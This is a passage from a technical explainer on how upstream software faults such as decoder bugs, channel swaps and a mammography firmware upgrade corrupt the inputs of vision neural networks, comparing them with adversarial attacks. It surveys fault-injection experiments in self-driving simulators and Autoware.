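so changing the weight to w·a and adding w·b to the constant gives almost the same output as before (the borders of the image can differ slightly). For the double normalisation above, a is 0.225 and b is 0.45. But somebody has to know which fault it is. A script that tried different channel orders recovered practically all the accuracy lost to reversed channels, and less than a fifth of the accuracy lost to inverted brightness, which nobody had included in the script.

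### A software upgrade in breast screening

The best-documented case from practice comes from breast screening in the Grampian region of Scotland. Researchers retrospectively ran a commercial AI reader on mammograms from 55,916 screening visits between 2016 and 2019, so its output did not affect any patient. The AI scores each case from 0 to 1 and recalls the woman for further tests if the score reaches a threshold. The maker's original threshold would have recalled 47.7% of the women, so the maker used some of the local images to set a new one.

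With the new threshold, the recall rate still jumped on each of four mammography machines when the machine's software was upgraded from version 1.7 to version 1.8. The AI's monthly recall rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% before the upgrade and between 23.8% and 38.6% afterwards, although the AI itself had not changed. The four machines were upgraded on different dates, so a change in the population of patients is an unlikely explanation.

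The radiologists' results hardly changed. The first human reader recalled between 3.8% and 6.9% of women per month before the upgrade and between 2.5% and 7.9% after it. Their accuracy didn't fall either. The upgrade included several enhancements that may have altered the images, but any changes evidently made little difference to the radiologists.

The maker then set separate thresholds of 0.2712 for the old version and 0.4319 for the new one. With these thresholds, the AI recalled 13.0% of women and found 277 of the 303 cancers that screening had detected in the test group. Without the correction, a hospital would at least have noticed the many unnecessary recalls. An upgrade that lowered the scores would have been more dangerous, because the AI would have missed cancers while its lower recall rate looked like an improvement.

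Later work suggests that the problem is wider than one product, but it doesn't establish how often software is the cause. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's mammography AI at 12 sites, where a shift in the data again forced the developers to recalibrate the threshold. Different patients or machines can also cause such a shift. AuntMinnieEurope's *Mammographic image quality impacts performance of AI more than radiologists* reports that Verboom and colleagues simulated five image-quality problems, such as noise and poor contrast, on 80 mammograms. The problems affected two commercial AI systems more than they affected 13 expert radiologists. The sample was small, but the direction of the effect agrees with the Scottish case.

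Whether the Scottish machines had a fault depends on what they were supposed to deliver. If they only had to give radiologists good pictures, version 1.8 worked properly and the images were not corrupted. The images were corrupted only if the machines' specification also required them to preserve the brightness and contrast on which the AI's threshold depended. Such a requirement is unlikely, since nobody had previously evaluated the AI on this model of machine.

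The combination of machine and AI did have a systematic fault, however. The threshold suited one version of the mammography software but not the next, and the same problem would occur at any hospital with the same two products. Placing the fault in the combination is more useful than placing it in the upgrade, because retesting the AI before each upgrade would have exposed the problem, while debugging the mammography software would achieve nothing. The same reasoning applies to a car maker that replaces one correct resizing library with another.

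The word "fault" can cover a software upgrade without covering every change in the data, such as a change in the patients. An upgrade has a version number and an installation date, and somebody decides to install it. An organisation can therefore make retesting a condition of installing it, but has no such control over who comes to be screened.

### Defects in image libraries

Image libraries also contain ordinary bugs. In *Summoning Demons*, Stevens, Hong and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs that an attacker could use to make machine-learning software give wrong results. They found seven, three of them in OpenCV, a widely used computer-vision library. Two of the OpenCV bugs corrupted memory, and the third made the library render certain JPEG images only partially. One such image was a correctly formatted file that clearly showed a face in another program, but OpenCV's face detector did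 not detect the face.

The researchers found this image with a tool that altered a photograph about ten million times and favoured alterations that reached new parts of the code. That number does not indicate how often an ordinary camera would trigger the bug. But the bug did not depend on what the face detector had learned, and a file from an unusual camera would corrupt the detector's input in the same way as an attacker's file if it triggered the bug. The specific bugs date from 2016, and current versions of these libraries have different ones.

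Stevens and colleagues also found a stray write in Malheur, a program that sorts malicious software into groups. One damaged file could overwrite the stored data of other files. In a camera system, a bug of this type could let one malformed frame from the rear camera change a good frame from the front camera.

Three of the bugs received entries in CVE, the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities, because an attacker could use them to run code or crash the program. According to Stevens and colleagues, the bugs that only led to wrong results received no entries, and maintainers declined to fix many of them. A car maker that follows only the security notices for its image library could therefore keep shipping a decoder with a known bug that changes the picture.

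## Whether an accidental corruption can act like an attack

The harm from a faulty driver or decoder depends on whether its change to the input happens to point in a harmful direction, since only an attacker searches for one. A simple model shows that random noise is extremely unlikely to point in such a direction, but software faults rarely resemble random noise.

### The arithmetic for a linear score

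Suppose a classifier computes a single score from an image and answers "pedestrian" if the score is positive:

s = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x contains the n pixel values and w the weights. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ.

If an attacker may change each value by at most ε, the best choice is to lower every value that has a positive weight and raise every value that has a negative one. The score then falls by

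ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Now suppose an accident adds or subtracts ε at each value, with equal probability and independently of the other values. Most of the contributions cancel out. The average change in the score is zero, and its standard deviation is ε times the Euclidean norm of w:

ε√(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

If all weights have the same size c, the first expression equals εcn and the second equals εc√n, so the attack is √n times as strong as one standard deviation of the noise. Many image classifiers take 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 input values, so their √n is about 388.

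If an attacker can just push an image over the boundary by changing every value by one grey level, then for random changes of the same size the boundary is 388 standard deviations away. The random changes would have to be 388 grey levels, about 1.5 times the full range from black to white, to bring the boundary within one standard deviation. Even then, only about 16% of the random patterns would change the answer.

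A large fleet doesn't change this much. Ten million cars that each drive for an hour a day process about 4 × 10¹⁴ frames a year at 30 frames a second. If each frame had fresh random noise, the rarest event the fleet could expect to see once in that year would lie about 7.8 standard deviations from the mean. The noise would still need an amplitude of about 50 grey levels to cause a single wrong answer on images like this one.

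The figure of 388 assumes equal weights, which give the largest possible ratio. If the score depended equally on 1,000 of the values and ignored the rest, the ratio would be about 32. The noise needed to change the answer also depends on the image, and ordinary noise can be enough when the image is borderline. For example, an image of a pedestrian at dusk whom the classifier barely recognises may be only a twentieth of a grey level from the boundary. Random changes of 19 grey levels would then put the boundary just one standard deviation of the score away.

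### Random noise in real networks

Neural networks are not linear, but the boundary between two classes can still be nearly flat close to a given image. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the rule for linear classifiers holds approximately if the boundary curves little enough. Random noise must then be about √d times as large as the smallest attack to change the classification, where d is the number of inputs.

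They also studied a case between noise and attack, in which somebody picks m directions at random and searches for the smallest harmful combination of them. This combination is about √(d/m) times as large as the smallest unrestricted attack. If m is 1% of d, the factor is only 10.

In measurements on four classifiers, with 1,000 images each, the average was within 10% of this prediction. However, the smallest m was d/100, so the measurements don't test purely random noise, for which m is 1. For that case, Fawzi and colleagues show a photograph of a cauliflower that a network classified as an artichoke once the random noise was clearly visible. Much fainter noise was enough when it was found by searching among ten random directions.

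Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, successfully attacked a standard ResNet50 on 94.2% of a set of ImageNet photographs. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of these photographs, up to ten times as large as the smallest attack they had found. At least one of the 2,000 changed the network's answer for only 2.5% of the photographs. Testing with random noise can therefore make a network look robust even if nearly every image is open to attack.

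Noise did more damage to small images, as the √n rule predicts. For traffic signs of 30 × 30 pixels, √n is only 52. Sutton and colleagues could attack 77% of the test images. Random noise up to ten times the size of the attack fooled the network on 36% of those images.

Still, the linear model underestimates how often noise causes failures. With noise ten times as large as the attack, a flat boundary in the ImageNet test would be about 39 standard deviations away, so no photograph should have failed, but some did. Either the boundary curves towards some images or the attack algorithm missed smaller perturbations. The test was also short, equivalent to 67 seconds of video (2,000 frames at 30 frames a second). Even if none of 2,000 independent trials fails, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.15% (at 95% confidence), or about 160 frames an hour.

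Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, reason in the opposite direction, from errors in noise to attacks. Suppose noise with standard deviation σ at each pixel value makes a linear classifier wrong a fraction μ of the time. The distance from the clean image to the nearest error is then

distance = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For μ = 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33. If σ is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the nearest error is at distance 0.23. In a small colour image with 3,072 values, a typical noise pattern of this strength has length 5.54. A 1% error rate under noise thus implies an error about 24 times closer than the noise itself.

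Real networks were close to this prediction. In one example, noise of length 31.4 made a network classify a panda as a miniature poodle 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts a perturbation with the same effect at distance 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. Ford and colleagues conclude that attacks and errors in noise are two signs of the same weakness. On this view, both reach the same region of wrong answers near the image, but an attacker finds its closest point, while noise enters it only occasionally and much further out.

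Part of their argument does not require a flat boundary. If a classifier of any kind is wrong on a fraction μ of the noisy versions of an image, with μ below one half, then at least half of those noisy versions lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. So when a camera image is bad enough to cause occasional errors, most of the images that the network still classifies correctly are close to an error. A second, much smaller corruption could then cause an error if it is in the right direction.

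### Structured perturbations

The √n rule depends on cancellation, and a software fault may not cancel. Suppose a fault makes every value in the image 50 grey levels brighter. If 51% of the weights are positive, 49% are negative and all have the same size c, the score changes by

50 × (0.51 − 0.49) × cn = cn

This is exactly the effect of the one-level attack. Random noise of 50 grey levels would fall almost eight standard deviations short of that effect. The offset isn't subtle, but nobody had to search for it, and it changes the score by the same amount in every frame. If the fault had darkened the image instead, the score would have moved the other way.

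Correlation between neighbouring pixels can also increase or remove the effect of accidental errors. Many image formats divide the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, so an error in a decoder may shift all 64 values in a block by the same amount. If the weights within each block are equal, the errors add up within the block and cancel only between blocks. The standard deviation of the total is then eight times as large as for independent errors, and the attacker's advantage falls from 388 to about 49. If the weights within each block sum to zero, the errors have no effect. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extends the theory to sparse, quantisation and correlated noise. These are closer to software faults than independent noise is, but they are still random.

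Reversing the colour channels changes an image systematically. Exchanging red and blue in the image has the same effect on a linear score as exchanging the classifier's red and blue weights, which in effect makes it a different classifier. If red and blue differ by 30 grey levels at every pixel of a 224 × 224 image, the perturbation has a Euclidean length of about 9,500 grey levels, compared with 388 for the one-level attack. If its direction were random, the shift in score needed to change the answer would be almost 16 standard deviations. Yet Qiu and colleagues measured accuracy losses of 7–19% from reversed channels. These losses are hard to explain unless faults of this kind are much better aligned with the network's sensitivities than noise is.

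A tiny geometric error can also reduce accuracy more than random noise does. In *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks*, Graese, Rozsa and Boult (2016) shifted 10,000 handwritten digits one pixel to the right. Accuracy fell from 98.96% to 94.95%, while a small amount of random noise left it at 98.95%. An off-by-one error in a cropping routine would produce the same shift. Further training on altered digits restored the lost accuracy.

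In these experiments, JPEG compression came closest to acting like an attack, although nobody had designed it to mislead the network. Ford and colleagues trained a network on noisy photographs and tested it on photographs with strong noise. It classified 57% of them correctly when the test program added the noise in memory, but only 10% when the program read the published versions, which had been saved as JPEG files. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions. In one case, the network's answer changed from "space shuttle" with 99% confidence to "submarine" with 52%.

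But this result depends heavily on the network and the noise. Averaged over five noise levels, compression lowered the noise-trained network's accuracy from 67.5% to 40.3%, but an ordinarily trained network's only from 40.3% to 36.6%. In *SysNoise*, which used clean photographs, changing the decoder lowered a classifier's accuracy by about one point. Compression alone is therefore usually a small problem, but it can be a large one when the image is already poor and the network has learned to rely on details that compression removes.

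Regular patterns may be another way for an accidental corruption to act like an attack. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that vision networks are consistently sensitive to particular spatial frequencies, meaning wave patterns that repeat at a certain spacing. These frequencies depend on the training data, the training method and the network's design. A bug that brightens every second row adds a single wave pattern. The same bug might have no effect on one network but mislead the network that replaces it.

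Attackers can also compute a universal perturbation, a single pattern that fools a network on many different images. In a linear model, a fixed pattern δ can do this because it shifts every image's score by the same amount, w·δ. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht et al., 2021) reports that universal perturbations often work on other networks too. A constant overlay, such as a stripe from a stray memory write, could therefore in principle cause errors in scene after scene. But universal perturbations are computed to fool a network, so they don't show that ordinary overlays cause such errors.

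An experiment by Fawzi and colleagues has the same limitation. They hid a faint combination of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in a photograph, and the network classified it as a pineapple. A logging program might write words like these into a frame buffer by mistake, but in the experiment a search chose the strength of each word.

Engineers who have both the correct frame x and the corrupted frame x′ can measure how closely a fault resembles an attack. They blend the two frames, x + t(x′ − x), and raise t from 0 until the network's answer changes. They then divide the length of the perturbation at that point by the length of the smallest attack on x. The ratio is close to 1 for a fault that works like an attack and about √n for one that works like random noise. If the colour swap above changed the answer at t = 0.5, the perturbation's length would be about 4,750 grey levels and the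 ratio about 12, which is far from the value for an optimal attack but much further from the value for noise.

### The dispute over attacks without an attacker

Part of the dispute is about how to define an adversarial example. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) quotes a common definition that requires an attacker to have designed the input intentionally. *MagNet* (2017) also limits the term to inputs that an attacker generates artificially, although it accepts that every imperfect classifier gets some natural inputs wrong. The definition by Huang and colleagues does not require an adversary.

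*Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?* (2016) defines a natural adversarial image as one that a network misclassifies but would classify correctly after an imperceptible change. Other researchers use a similar term more loosely. According to *Err on the Side of Texture* (2024), the "natural adversarial examples" in the ImageNet-A collection are unaltered photographs that networks misclassify with confidence, possibly because of misleading textures. Networks can therefore make confident errors without an attacker, but researchers disagree about whether such errors are common enough to matter for safety.

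*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) argues that developers need no defence against adversarial attacks if there is no adversary. The paper's main example is a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from camera images. Training assumes that images are independent and identically distributed, meaning that each is a separate draw from the same source. Adversarial examples violate this assumption because attackers construct them carefully. Valentin concludes that if real images satisfy the assumption, adversarial examples will not occur naturally, or will do so only with minimal likelihood.

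The argument is sound for images from the training source, apart from the errors that the network makes on them anyway. But a systematic fault violates the same assumption without an adversary. If a decoder swaps red and blue, its images in effect come from a different source, and the errors are not independent, because the next frame has the same fault. Valentin proposes separate tests to recognise images that differ from the training data, which would cover a corrupted frame. His conclusion is therefore a reasonable basis for skipping defences against deliberate attacks, but not for assuming that the input will be correct.

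Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth (2023), in *Safety-critical computer vision*, take the opposite position. They consider small perturbations inevitable in real systems, with causes that include calculation errors, sensor failure, component failure, packet loss, dust, lens flare and rain. They say any of these could "inadvertently become adversarial", and that attacks simulate such failures. They infer that the failure rate under attack estimates the upper bound of the failure rate in adverse but ordinary conditions.

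Perturbations do arise without an attacker, and a perfect attack would be the worst case among perturbations up to the size that the attacker may use. Software faults have no such limit. In the linear example, an offset of 100 grey levels moves the score twice as far as the one-level attack, so an image that withstands the attack could still fail under the fault. An attack on the pixels also doesn't test what happens when a frame arrives two seconds late with every pixel intact. For faults that do stay within the limit, the worst case can greatly overestimate the harm. Sutton and colleagues' attack succeeded on 94.2% of the photographs, while much larger random noise affected few of them.

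Houben and colleagues, from German research institutes and the car industry, suggest that robustness against attacks "might be more of a security issue than a safety issue". They call robustness against common corruptions, such as noise and changes in weather, brightness or colour, highly relevant to safety. They also warn that the corruptions in standard tests may not be the ones that matter in a given application. A team that tests only fog and noise would have no results for torn frames or double normalisation.

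Some evidence supports treating the two kinds of robustness separately. Ford and colleagues found that training against attacks improved results under noise and blur, but lowered accuracy from about 85% to 55% on images with the most severe contrast change. The link between errors in noise and attacks therefore doesn't extend to every corruption.

Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Understanding of Misclassification*, looked for different causes inside the image. They measured how much two pixels i and j contribute together, beyond what each contributes alone. With a set S of other pixels visible and the rest masked, the interaction is

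f(S with i and j) − f(S with i) − f(S with j) + f(S)

where f measures the network's support for the correct class. For example, if the four values are 1.5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the interaction is 0.8, so the pixels are worth more together. Interactions with few other pixels visible reflect local detail, and those with most of the image visible reflect larger patterns.

Sumiyasu and colleagues found that in images the network misclassified after an attack, interactions in the larger patterns had become much stronger, which suggests that the attack had created misleading features. In misclassified images with artificial fog, local interactions had become weaker, which suggests that the fog had destroyed useful detail. The samples had only fifty images each, and fog is not a software fault. Software faults may have either effect, since a decoder that blurs the picture may act like the fog, while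 a stray icon in the frame could add a misleading feature.

Graese and colleagues questioned whether real attacks are much of a threat. They tested 10,000 attacked digits that the network had misclassified. The network classified 65% of them correctly after a one-pixel shift, and 99% after conversion to pure black and white. Attacks on more complex images are less fragile. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), a large fraction of attacked photographs still fooled the classifier after passing through a phone camera. But the digit results show that an attacker may depend on upstream software to deliver a finely tuned pattern exactly. A fault such as a 90-degree rotation does not rely on a finely tuned pattern that a one-pixel shift could disrupt.

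### Attack and fault compared

The table compares a deliberate attack on the input data with a systematic fault in upstream software.

| | Adversarial attack | Upstream software fault |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Somebody wants a wrong output | Nobody wants one |
| Search | An algorithm looks for a harmful direction, using the network itself or a substitute | None; the code and the image determine the direction |
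| Size | Usually small, so that people don't notice | Anything from less than one grey level to a completely different picture |
| Persistence | As long as the attacker has access; one pattern may work on many frames | Every frame, or whenever the triggering conditions recur, until somebody corrects the software |
| Detectability | The attacker can adapt the perturbation to known checks | The fault doesn't adapt, but may be of a kind that no check covers |
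| Correlation across redundant channels | A pattern for one network often fools another; separate cameras may need separate patterns | Every channel that uses the same faulty software can fail together |

Testing during development tends to select, weakly, for faults that are hard to notice, because testers remove those that crash the program or visibly ruin the test pictures. Unlike an attacker's algorithm, this process doesn't favour the changes to the input that fool the network most. If anything, tests that measure accuracy remove some of the most harmful faults.

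The correlation between channels can matter more than the lack of a search. Suppose a car runs two different networks on the same decoded image, and brakes if either detects a pedestrian. The decoder corrupts 1% of the frames. Each network misses the pedestrian in 10% of the corrupted frames and in none of the others, so each fails in 0.1% of all frames. If the failures were independent, both networks would fail together in one frame in a million. In fact, even if they fail independently of each other within the corrupted frames, both fail in

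0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

of all frames, which is 100 times as often. If both miss the pedestrian in the same corrupted frames, the second network is no help at all. An attacker would have to find a pattern that fools both networks, whereas the decoder delivers the same bad image to both of them as a matter of course.

Like an attack, a corrupted input can therefore make a correctly working network give a wrong answer, sometimes a confident one, and in rare cases the change to the input is almost invisible. However, random corruption almost never produces the tiny perturbations that an attacker can compute, and even structured faults usually need a much larger change to do the same damage. This offers a safety engineer only limited reassurance, because faults can also cause large changes.

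## What fault-injection experiments have found

Engineers use fault injection to find out whether a perturbation will make a car crash, which they can't tell from the perturbation's size. They introduce faults on purpose and measure the effects.

Researchers first choose a fault model, which describes what goes wrong (for example, every frame arrives 200 ms late), and an injection point, the place in the system where they introduce the fault. They then run the system on clean data (the golden runs) and repeat the same runs with the fault. A simulator may behave slightly differently each time, so it can take many golden runs to learn how much variation is normal.

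Engineers can compare the clean and faulty runs by counting the network's errors, such as wrong labels or missed objects, or by counting the vehicle's collisions. The two measures can give different results. If a detector loses a car in one frame and finds it again in the next, the network has made an error but the vehicle may still brake in time. The injection point also determines which parts of the system an experiment tests. A change to the image tests everything from the network onwards, while a change to the list of detected objects tests only planning and control.

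Earlier work mostly tested the neural network alone. Researchers compare the accuracy of different networks on common-corruption benchmarks, which are standard sets of photographs with added noise, blur, fog or compression. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) describes such tests as useful for diagnosing a component, but notes that they usually leave out the rest of the driving software.

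### Corrupted camera images

Ceccarelli and Secci wrote a program that imitates camera failures and applied 130 variations of these failures to several hundred street photographs. They ran six car detectors on the altered photographs and scored the detectors by average precision (AP), which is precision averaged over 40 levels of recall. Precision is the share of a detector's boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real cars it finds. A box counts as right only if it overlaps the true box by at least 70%.

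Most of the failures come from weather, dirt or broken parts. The closest to upstream software faults are those in the camera's image processor, which turns the sensor's raw data into a picture. When the fault-injection program left out colour reconstruction, four detectors scored 0%, a fifth crashed, and the sixth scored 89%. The program also made these pictures larger than the originals, which may explain some of the loss. Leaving out noise reduction or sharpening lowered the scores gradually.

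Software faults could produce some of the same pictures as the hardware failures. To imitate a missing colour filter, the program converted the photographs to greyscale with a standard formula. A decoder that loses the colour information would deliver much the same picture. Four of the six detectors fell below 10%, although a person can easily recognise a car in a black-and-white photograph. A fifth lost only 3% on the same measure, and the sixth stopped with an error. That error may mean that the conversion also changed the file format, in which case the scores exaggerate the effect of losing colour.

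Two of the detectors compare pictures from a pair of cameras. Ceccarelli and Secci corrupted only one picture of each pair, but large changes in brightness still severely reduced the scores. A network that needs both pictures therefore cannot use the second camera as a backup.

They also tested a driving agent, a network that plans a path from a single front camera, in the open-source driving simulator CARLA. They made 150 clean runs and 150 runs with each of 17 failures, a total of 2,700 runs or about 80 hours of simulated driving. The clean runs had 4 collisions. Runs with a single dead pixel had 5 and runs with faint stripes had 6, only slightly more than the clean runs.

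Completely black pictures were among the worst failures in the experiment, along with strong blur and noise. The car still completed some runs with black pictures on straight roads, because it drove blindly ahead and nothing was in the way. Most collisions happened in turns. A frame buffer that the device driver never fills may also contain only zeros, and a test on an empty straight road could make this fault look harmless.

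### Attacks and faults in the same simulator

Piazzesi, Hong and Ceccarelli (2022), in *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator*, studied both attacks and faults on the same driving agent. In the attack runs, a program changed every camera image before the network received it. The table gives the results for 120 runs of each kind. Runs that ended in neither of the ways listed in the table ran out of time.

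| Change to the images | Runs completed | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 19 |
| Spatial Transformation (rotates and shifts the image) | 97 | 18 |
| HopSkipJump (starts with a large change and shrinks it) | 62 | 56 |
| NewtonFool (lowers the probability of the original answer) | 20 | 99 |
| Basic Iterative Method (increases the network's error in small steps) | 0 | 120 |

The harmless attack, Spatial Transformation, most resembles a software fault, since a decoder or cropping routine can also rotate or shift a picture. But the attack's result is weak evidence that such faults are harmless. The settings allowed rotations of up to 160 degrees and shifts of up to 80% of the image, but the attack probably made much smaller changes, because the agent could hardly have driven normally with pictures altered that much. Piazzesi and colleagues report only the permitted maximums.

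The most harmful attack could also make large changes to the input, up to 0.2 for each value, which is 51 grey levels if the values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do. In every run, the car immediately turned right and drove off the road.

The faults in this study were inside the network rather than in its input. When the program overwrote one neuron with a random value between −1,000 and 1,000, the car completed 4 of 20 runs. With values between −10,000 and 10,000, it completed none. When the program overwrote a single weight instead, the car completed 16 of 20 runs with either range.

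These numbers can't show whether faults or attacks are more dangerous. The researchers chose values at least a thousand times larger than the limits of the injection tool's default range, −1 to 1, and a different choice would have given a different result. They also did only 5 runs per route with faults, compared with 30 for each attack. If a car fails in all 5 runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 45% (at 95% confidence).

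### How errors travel through driving software

A wrong output from the network doesn't always affect braking. Autoware consists of many small programs, called nodes, that send messages to each other. Gan and colleagues injected 14,196 errors into Autoware over 30 days and traced how far each one spread. They flipped bits in the processor's registers, and added random errors to the nodes' outputs to imitate software bugs. To imitate attacks on perception, they changed the label or bounding box of a detected object. They compared the results with 5,000 fault-free runs.

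None of the errors in the seven perception nodes reached the steering, throttle and brake commands. The share of errors that reached them was 23.4% for the node that works out the car's position from lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light), 80.6% for one of the last nodes before the commands, and 100% for the node that decides what the car should do next.

Gan and colleagues attribute the 0% to the combination of camera and lidar data. Autoware compares the boxes from the two sensors and discards any camera box that has no match. It then combines the remaining boxes with the raw lidar points to make a map of obstacles. If the camera's detector misses a pedestrian, the lidar points still mark the pedestrian's location as occupied. A car that relies only on cameras would not have this protection. The result also does not cover faults that affect both sensors, such as an error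 in their shared clock.

Other parts of the software also weaken errors. A filter near the end smooths out sudden jumps, and some nodes ignore values they don't need at the moment. A brief error in speed also has little effect on the position calculated from it. If the speed is wrong by 10 m/s for one step of 0.1 s, the position is off by only 1 m. But a systematic fault that repeats the error at every step would put the position 100 m off after ten seconds, unless another measurement corrects it.

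The 0% figure also depends on how the researchers counted failures. They counted a command as corrupted only if it lay outside the fault-free range by more than three times the mean value, so smaller errors counted as masked. If the injections were spread evenly over the 26 outputs, each received about 546, and finding no failures in that many trials is compatible with a true rate of about 0.5%. In the nodes that prepare the lidar data, the researchers moved at most 80 points out of about a thousand or more, which is a mild fault compared with a completely stale scan.

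Nascimento and colleagues got a very different result by injecting errors after the perception stage. Their simulated car had to cross a street without traffic lights while five other vehicles had the right of way. Instead of running a neural network on camera images, a program took the vehicles' positions from the simulator, added ordinary sensor errors and passed the list to a controller that looked for a gap in the traffic. In 9,661 of the 18,356 runs, the program could also distort the list. The researchers call such distortions hallucinations, whether they come from a software bug, an attack or a dirty lens.

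The table compares the odds of a collision with those in the undistorted runs, which were about 1 in 100.

| Injected error | Odds of a collision, relative to undistorted runs |
|---|---|
| A vehicle is missing from the list | 5.20 |
| All vehicles in one region are missing | 4.92 |
| Positions are rotated around the car | 2.52 |
| The list contains a vehicle that doesn't exist | 2.23 |
| The list is late | 1.81 |
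| Distances are wrong by a constant factor | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

The delays are especially relevant to upstream software because stale frames would cause them. A delay of 0.29 s had no significant effect on the odds, but a delay of 0.58 s tripled them. At 54 km/h, the crossing traffic's top speed, a vehicle travels 4.4 m in 0.29 s and 8.7 m in 0.58 s.

These numbers are specific to one crossing. Rotating the positions 25 degrees to the right made the odds seven times as high, while rotating them to the left had no significant effect. Removing the third vehicle from the list, or adding a false one in its place, reduced the odds by about three quarters. Nascimento and colleagues think the layout and timing of the traffic probably explain these differences.

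The table also understates the effect of a permanent fault, because a systematic software fault would be present in every run, while most of the runs counted here had no distortion. In half of the conditions, a random draw at the start of each run determined whether the program would distort the list for the whole run. The probability was 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%, so on average 18.2% of these runs contained a distortion. About 4% of all the runs in these conditions ended in a collision. Since the runs without a distortion would have had the usual rate of about 1%, roughly one in six of the runs with a distortion must have ended in a collision.

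The study also reports that the distortions brought the car closer to other vehicles, but this result is doubtful. In the same group of runs, the average minimum distance fell by 1.73 m from a normal value of 8.62 m. Even if the distance had been zero in every run with a distortion (18.2% of the runs), the average would have fallen by only 1.57 m, so something else must have differed between the two sets of runs. The collision odds are more believable, because they didn't change significantly at probabilities of 1% and 5% and rose steadily at higher probabilities.

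The two experiments are consistent because Autoware could check the wrong bounding boxes from the camera against lidar data, whereas the controller at the crossing had no second source of information. Whether a perception error matters therefore depends a lot on whether data from an independent sensor can correct it later in the pipeline.

### Telling attacks from hardware faults

In *AI-based Classification of Intentional vs. Unintentional Corruptions in the Split Computing context*, Esposito, Magliano and colleagues (2025) tried to build a program that could tell accidental corruption from an attack. In split computing, a small device runs the first layers of a network (the head) and sends the resulting numbers, called a feature map, to a server that runs the rest (the tail). Knowing the cause of a corruption helps an operator choose a response, such as encrypting the link after an attack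 or running the whole network on the server if the device's hardware is faulty.

The researchers used 50 photographs and five versions of the ResNet-50 classifier, which differ in how strongly they compress the feature map. To simulate an attack, they changed a photograph step by step until the classifier gave a wrong answer, and recorded the feature map from the head. To simulate a faulty graphics processor, they flipped bits in the feature map itself. They then trained a small neural network to decide which had happened. Its accuracy ranged from 75.91% to 93.91%, depending on the version, compared with 50% for guessing. At the highest accuracy, it made about 109 errors in 1,792 test cases.

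The two kinds of corruption therefore have different patterns, at least in these data. That is little evidence of a difference in their effects, since both can cause a wrong answer. The patterns may differ simply because the attacker changes the photograph and the head still computes the feature map in the normal way, whereas a flipped bit can produce a number that the head would never compute. For example, flipping the highest exponent bit of 0.5 in the usual 32-bit format turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

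A software fault before the network would resemble the attack in this respect. If a decoder swaps red and blue, the head still computes the feature map correctly from the wrong picture. The small network might therefore classify the fault as an attack, though the study did not test this. In four of the five versions, it already misclassified hardware faults as attacks more often than attacks as hardware faults. It also had no category for clean data, so it can identify a cause only after something else has detected the corruption. The study used only 50 original photographs, so it is hard to know how well the method would work on others.

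### Averages that hide dangerous errors

*Hardware faults that matter* (Qutub, Geissler and colleagues, 2022) explains why average precision (AP) can make a dangerous fault look harmless. Suppose a fault adds 100 false objects to a test set. AP ignores how these are distributed across images, so it can be the same whether one image contains all of them or 100 images contain one each. For a car, the first case is a single bad frame, while the second may be several seconds of false obstacles.

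AP also ranks the boxes by the detector's confidence, so false objects with low confidence come last and hardly affect the score, even if there are many. But braking software that accepts boxes at that confidence will still react to them.

Qutub and colleagues propose counting images instead. For each image, they compare the numbers of false and missed objects with those in the fault-free run:

corrupted share = images in which either number changed / all images

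The measure counts images separately if the calculation produced infinite or undefined values, because software can detect those. Experiments using this measure examined flipped bits in the network's weights and neurons. A single flipped bit could create more than 100 false objects in an image or remove about 90% of the correct detections. A bit stuck at 1 could produce false objects that persisted from frame to frame, which makes them harder for tracking software to dismiss.

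The same measure would work for corrupted inputs, but if a fault makes the detector miss the pedestrian in front of the car and find another on the pavement whom it had missed before, both numbers stay the same. The measure also gives equal weight to missing a pedestrian and missing a distant parked car.

Small differences in AP can be unreliable too. In the experiment by Ceccarelli and Secci, one pattern of dead pixels raised a detector's AP for locating cars in three dimensions from about 58% to 63%. Dead pixels are unlikely to have really improved the detector, so a loss of a few points from another failure may not mean much either.

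### From injected faults to risk on the road

The experiments cover only part of what upstream software can do wrong. The table lists the closest test for several faults.

| Upstream software fault | Closest experiment |
|---|---|
| The camera's image processor skips a step | Ceccarelli and Secci removed colour reconstruction, noise reduction and sharpening |
| Frames are black or have lost their colour | Ceccarelli and Secci injected such pictures as hardware failures |
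| Data arrives late | Nascimento and colleagues delayed the list of vehicles, not the images |
| A configuration file gives the wrong camera angle | Nascimento and colleagues rotated the vehicles' positions |
| A program sends a wrong value | Gan and colleagues added random errors to the outputs of nodes |
| Frames are torn, sheared or out of order | None of the six studies |

The gap exists partly because of how researchers divide up the subject. Qutub and colleagues excluded faults in the image because they think these belong with research on adversarial inputs. But that research mostly concerns deliberate attacks, so researchers in both fields can easily overlook a torn frame.

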